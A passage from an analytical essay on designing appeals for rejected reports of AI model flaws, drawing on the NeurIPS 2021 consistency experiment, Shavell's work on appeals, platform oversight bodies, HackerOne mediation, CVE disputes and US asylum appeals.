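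Letting both sides appeal to a final second panel does not make decisions more accurate here. The loser always appeals, so the second panel decides every report, and it is no more accurate than the first.

Appeals also help much less if the panels share a blind spot. In the earlier example, where one report in six misleads every judge, letting submitters appeal raises the share of genuine flaws accepted only from 79% to 85%.

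The organisers of NeurIPS 2021 used a rule much like the one that lets only submitters appeal. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues explain in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment* that a paper sent to two committees needed approval from only one, barring a fatal flaw. The two sets of committees each accepted about 23% of the 882 papers, and the conference accepted 298 (34%) under this rule. With the same judgments, requiring both committees to approve would have reduced acceptances to 99 (11%).

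The second chance also seems to have changed how authors behaved. After seeing their reviews, authors outside the experiment withdrew papers at a 45% higher rate than those in it. Beygelzimer and colleagues suspect this was because papers in the experiment had two chances of acceptance. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had given higher scores. People who submit flaw reports would probably also withdraw fewer weak reports if they had a second panel to try.

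### What the second panel knows

The NeurIPS committees didn't know about each other, but an appeal panel usually knows the first verdict. If it defers to that verdict in half of cases and judges the rest independently, it will correct half as many mistakes as a fully independent panel and add half as many new ones.

Some deference to the first panel is reasonable, because its verdict is evidence. In the example, only 16 of the 770 rejected reports show genuine flaws. If submitters appeal every rejection and the second panel decides by simple majority, it will correctly accept 14 reports and wrongly accept 122. If it needs four votes out of five to overturn a rejection, it will correctly accept 9 and wrongly accept 23.

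Submitters may be more selective than this. Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, argues that appeals use the losing side's knowledge of errors, so a second tribunal needs to hear only some of the cases. Suppose submitters appeal 60% of wrong rejections and 10% of correct ones. A second panel deciding by simple majority would then hear 85 reports instead of 770, recover 8 genuine flaws and wrongly accept 12 other reports.

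If submitters are this discerning, the appeal itself is evidence in the report's favour. Shavell assumed that the second judge would ignore this evidence, and defended the assumption in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process* (1996). A flaw panel could avoid weighing it at first if a clerk mixed appeals with new reports, so that the members voted without knowing which were which. They could then read the first panel's reasons, check for facts they had missed and vote again.

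New evidence can matter more than a new panel. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of attempts and the first panel missed it in 100 tries, another 200 tries have an 87% chance of producing it at least once. A reversal based on new evidence doesn't show that the first panel judged badly, so anyone using appeals to measure the quality of verdicts should count these reversals separately.

### How often existing appeals succeed

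A high success rate on appeal is weak evidence that most verdicts are wrong, because appealed cases are not typical. Suppose a vendor rejects 1,000 reports and is wrong about 50. If the submitters of 20 of those 50 reports appeal, along with the submitters of 19 of the other 950, a second panel that makes no mistakes will overturn 51% of the appealed rejections, although only 5% of the rejections were wrong.

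Appeals Centre Europe is an independent body that reviews social media platforms' decisions under EU law. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026, when it reviewed the content in 2,907 disputes and overturned the platform's decision in 59%. The centre disagreed with 52% of the challenged decisions to remove content and 63% of those to leave it up. Many complaints therefore had merit, but these figures don't measure how often platforms are wrong in general.

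Meta's Oversight Board reviews far fewer cases. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 558,235 appeals and 65 decisions, or about one decision for every 8,600 appeals. The report gives no overall rate of overturned decisions, and such a rate would be weak evidence about the appeals the board didn't choose. Of the 65 decisions, 31 were "summary" decisions, which cover cases where Meta changed its mind after the board selected them, apparently because the selection prompted it to look again.

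Security researchers who disagree with a company's decision on the bug bounty platform HackerOne can request mediation, which is a more direct equivalent of appealing a rejected flaw report. According to TechTarget's *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes*, HackerOne said it had ruled for the researcher in 74% of "valid mediation requests" in 2021 and 2022 up to that point. Tommy DeVoss, one of the platform's highest earners, called its mediation historically "worthless". Critics argued that HackerOne was unlikely to rule against the companies that pay it.

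Both accounts could be accurate. HackerOne counted only requests it considered valid, and it counted getting a company to pay on time as a success, as well as reversing a verdict. Mediators may also have limited power over the company. HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation* describes a process in which staff contact both sides and encourage a favourable outcome. HackerOne can also compensate researchers from its own fund, which had paid out $38,650 in 2022 when TechTarget reported.

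### Disputes over software vulnerabilities

People can challenge a published entry in CVE, the public list of software vulnerabilities. The CVE Program (2022) introduced a procedure in which the challenger sends written reasons to the organisation responsible for the entry, often the vendor. That organisation has three business days to acknowledge the dispute and normally another five to decide it. A challenger who is still unhappy can escalate to higher levels of the programme, ending with a council whose decisions are final.

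When neither side can prove its case, the CVE Program can keep an entry public with a "disputed" tag. Flaw panels could do the same with contested reports. But the tag can leave a disagreement open indefinitely, and the programme's board has discussed permanently disputed records as a continuing problem, according to its *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*.

Disputes over CVE entries are rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026) counts about 40,500 entries labelled 2025. Of these, 120 carried the disputed tag in January 2026, and the CVE programme had withdrawn 18 after a dispute. The figures for 2023 were similar, but the programme withdrew 82 disputed entries from 2024. These counts don't give a success rate, because they leave out disputes that ended with a corrected entry or no change. The paper, written by a CVE Board member, suggests that disputes may be rare because most entries are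 basically sound or because the process puts people off. The programme revised its dispute procedure in July 2025 after complaints that it was complex and opaque (CVE Program, 2025).

A researcher can also challenge a vendor's refusal to list a vulnerability. If the dispute is valid, MITRE, a nonprofit that helps run the programme, can create the entry itself. MITRE describes this as common when vendors list only vulnerabilities above a certain level of risk. The two sides may then agree about how the software behaves and disagree only about how serious a problem must be to be listed.

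### Asylum appeals and consistency

An appeals system should make verdicts more consistent by correcting the decisions of unusually strict or lenient judges. US asylum cases are a large test of this. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) found that one judge in Miami granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants, while another in the same building granted it to 88%. Applicants who lose can appeal to the Board of Immigration Appeals and then to a federal appeals court, which can send the case back for another decision.

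The appeals courts were inconsistent too. In 2004 and 2005, the court covering Virginia and nearby states sent back 1.9% of asylum cases, while the court covering Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin sent back 36.1%. Immigration judges in the two regions had granted asylum at similar rates, so harsher first decisions in one region don't seem to explain the difference.

Judges on the same appeals court sometimes differed too. In one court, only 1 of 16 judges voted to send cases back at a rate more than 50% above or below the court's average, while in another, 7 of 13 did. Small samples may explain part of the second result, since a judge with 25 votes would be that far from the average about a third of the time by chance.

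A second panel can also become stricter. In 2002, the US attorney general cut the size of the Board of Immigration Appeals and had single members decide most cases, often without giving reasons. Applicants' success rate fell from 37% in 2001 to 11% in 2005. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues can't say which rate was fairer, but they doubt that applicants' cases had simply become weaker, because the rate fell so fast. They couldn't compare individual members because the board kept no statistics on each member's decisions. A panel judging AI flaws should keep these records from the start.

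In *The failure of immigration appeals*, Hausman tested whether appeals corrected harsh judges. Stanford News' *Immigration appeals process lacks consistency, fairness, Stanford research shows* (2015) reports that he used data from more than 2 million cases. Some judges were up to three times as likely as colleagues in the same court to order deportation, but their orders were no more likely to be reversed on appeal.

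The explanation is that the board saw few of the decisions that most needed correcting. Harsh judges also tended to decide quickly, before immigrants had found a lawyer, and immigrants without lawyers rarely appeal. The government appealed less than a tenth as often as immigrants did, and in those appeals the board was more likely to reverse generous judges than harsh ones.

In *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, Shavell (2006) argues that the threat of an appeal improves first decisions even if few people bring one. But the threat has little effect when a judge's own conduct makes an appeal less likely. A vendor that rejects reports quickly and without explanation might face fewer appeals than one that explains its rejections in detail.

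Hausman recommends that the board also review a random sample of cases. A flaw panel could do the same. If a second panel reviewed 200 randomly chosen rejections and disagreed with 18% of them, the margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. Unlike a success rate on appeal, the disagreement rate would apply to all the vendor's rejections.

### Delay, repeat appeals and confidential evidence

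Appeals Centre Europe takes an average of 65 days to decide a dispute. If a flaw panel took this long, users might be exposed to the fault for two months, and the vendor might change the model before the panel ruled. Rushing, however, can move much of the work to the next level of appeal. When the Board of Immigration Appeals had to clear 55,000 cases in 180 days, an advocacy group calculated that each member would have to decide one every 15 minutes. Appeals to the federal courts rose from 200 a month in February 2002 to more than 1,000 by April 2004.

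Repeat appeals can increase the chance that a wrong claim is accepted. If each independent panel has a 16.3% chance of wrongly accepting a report, someone who submits it to five panels has a 59% chance of at least one acceptance. AI tools make it easy to reword the same claim each time. HackerOne asks researchers not to paste in long AI-generated descriptions of a bug's impact, and researchers who abuse mediation can lose access to it. HackerOne also requires a positive "signal", a score based on a researcher's past reports, which shuts out newcomers much as the lack of a lawyer shuts out immigrants. Allowing one appeal for each claim, whoever makes it, would limit repetition without shutting out newcomers.

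Some appeals depend on evidence that only the vendor holds. Cattell and colleagues propose letting the panel see confidential data, but the submitter may be unable to check or respond to it. The panel could at least publish what kind of data it saw and which part of the claim the data contradicted.

A vendor may also refuse to hand over the evidence. Counting the missing evidence against the vendor does little good if the vendor can ignore the result. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, can rule for the user by default if a platform doesn't supply the disputed content within 30 days. It did this in 7,378 cases, 72% of its decisions, mostly when users challenged account suspensions. But its decisions aren't binding, and it often doesn't learn whether platforms have carried them out.

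### Published reasons and precedents

When a panel publishes its reasons, submitters can judge whether an appeal is worth bringing, and later panels can treat similar cases alike. HackerOne encourages researchers seeking mediation to mention similar reports that had different outcomes, but they can do that only if they know about those reports. HackerOne's *Navigating Hacker Mediations* advises customers that repeated disputes about scope probably mean their rules need to be clearer.

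A precedent makes verdicts more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. Suppose 20 reports depend on whether a warning in the model card excuses invented court cases, and that this question has a right answer. If a different five-member panel decides each report, about three panels will get it wrong. If the first panel's answer binds the others, there is an 84% chance that all 20 verdicts will be right on this point and a 16% chance that all will be wrong.

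The first ruling therefore deserves extra care. A fifteen-member panel would have a 5% chance of error, and deciding the question once would take 15 judgements instead of 100. Later panels would still have to establish the facts of each report, and they should reopen the question if the card changes or someone brings a new argument.

A ruling that makes new law may matter to society but not to the person appealing (Shavell, 2010). A submitter who wants a bounty will probably drop the case once the vendor pays, and a vendor could use such payments to avoid an unwelcome precedent. The Oversight Board's summary decisions offer a way around this. Even if Meta reverses its decision after the board selects a case, the board still publishes an analysis of the original decision (*Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*).
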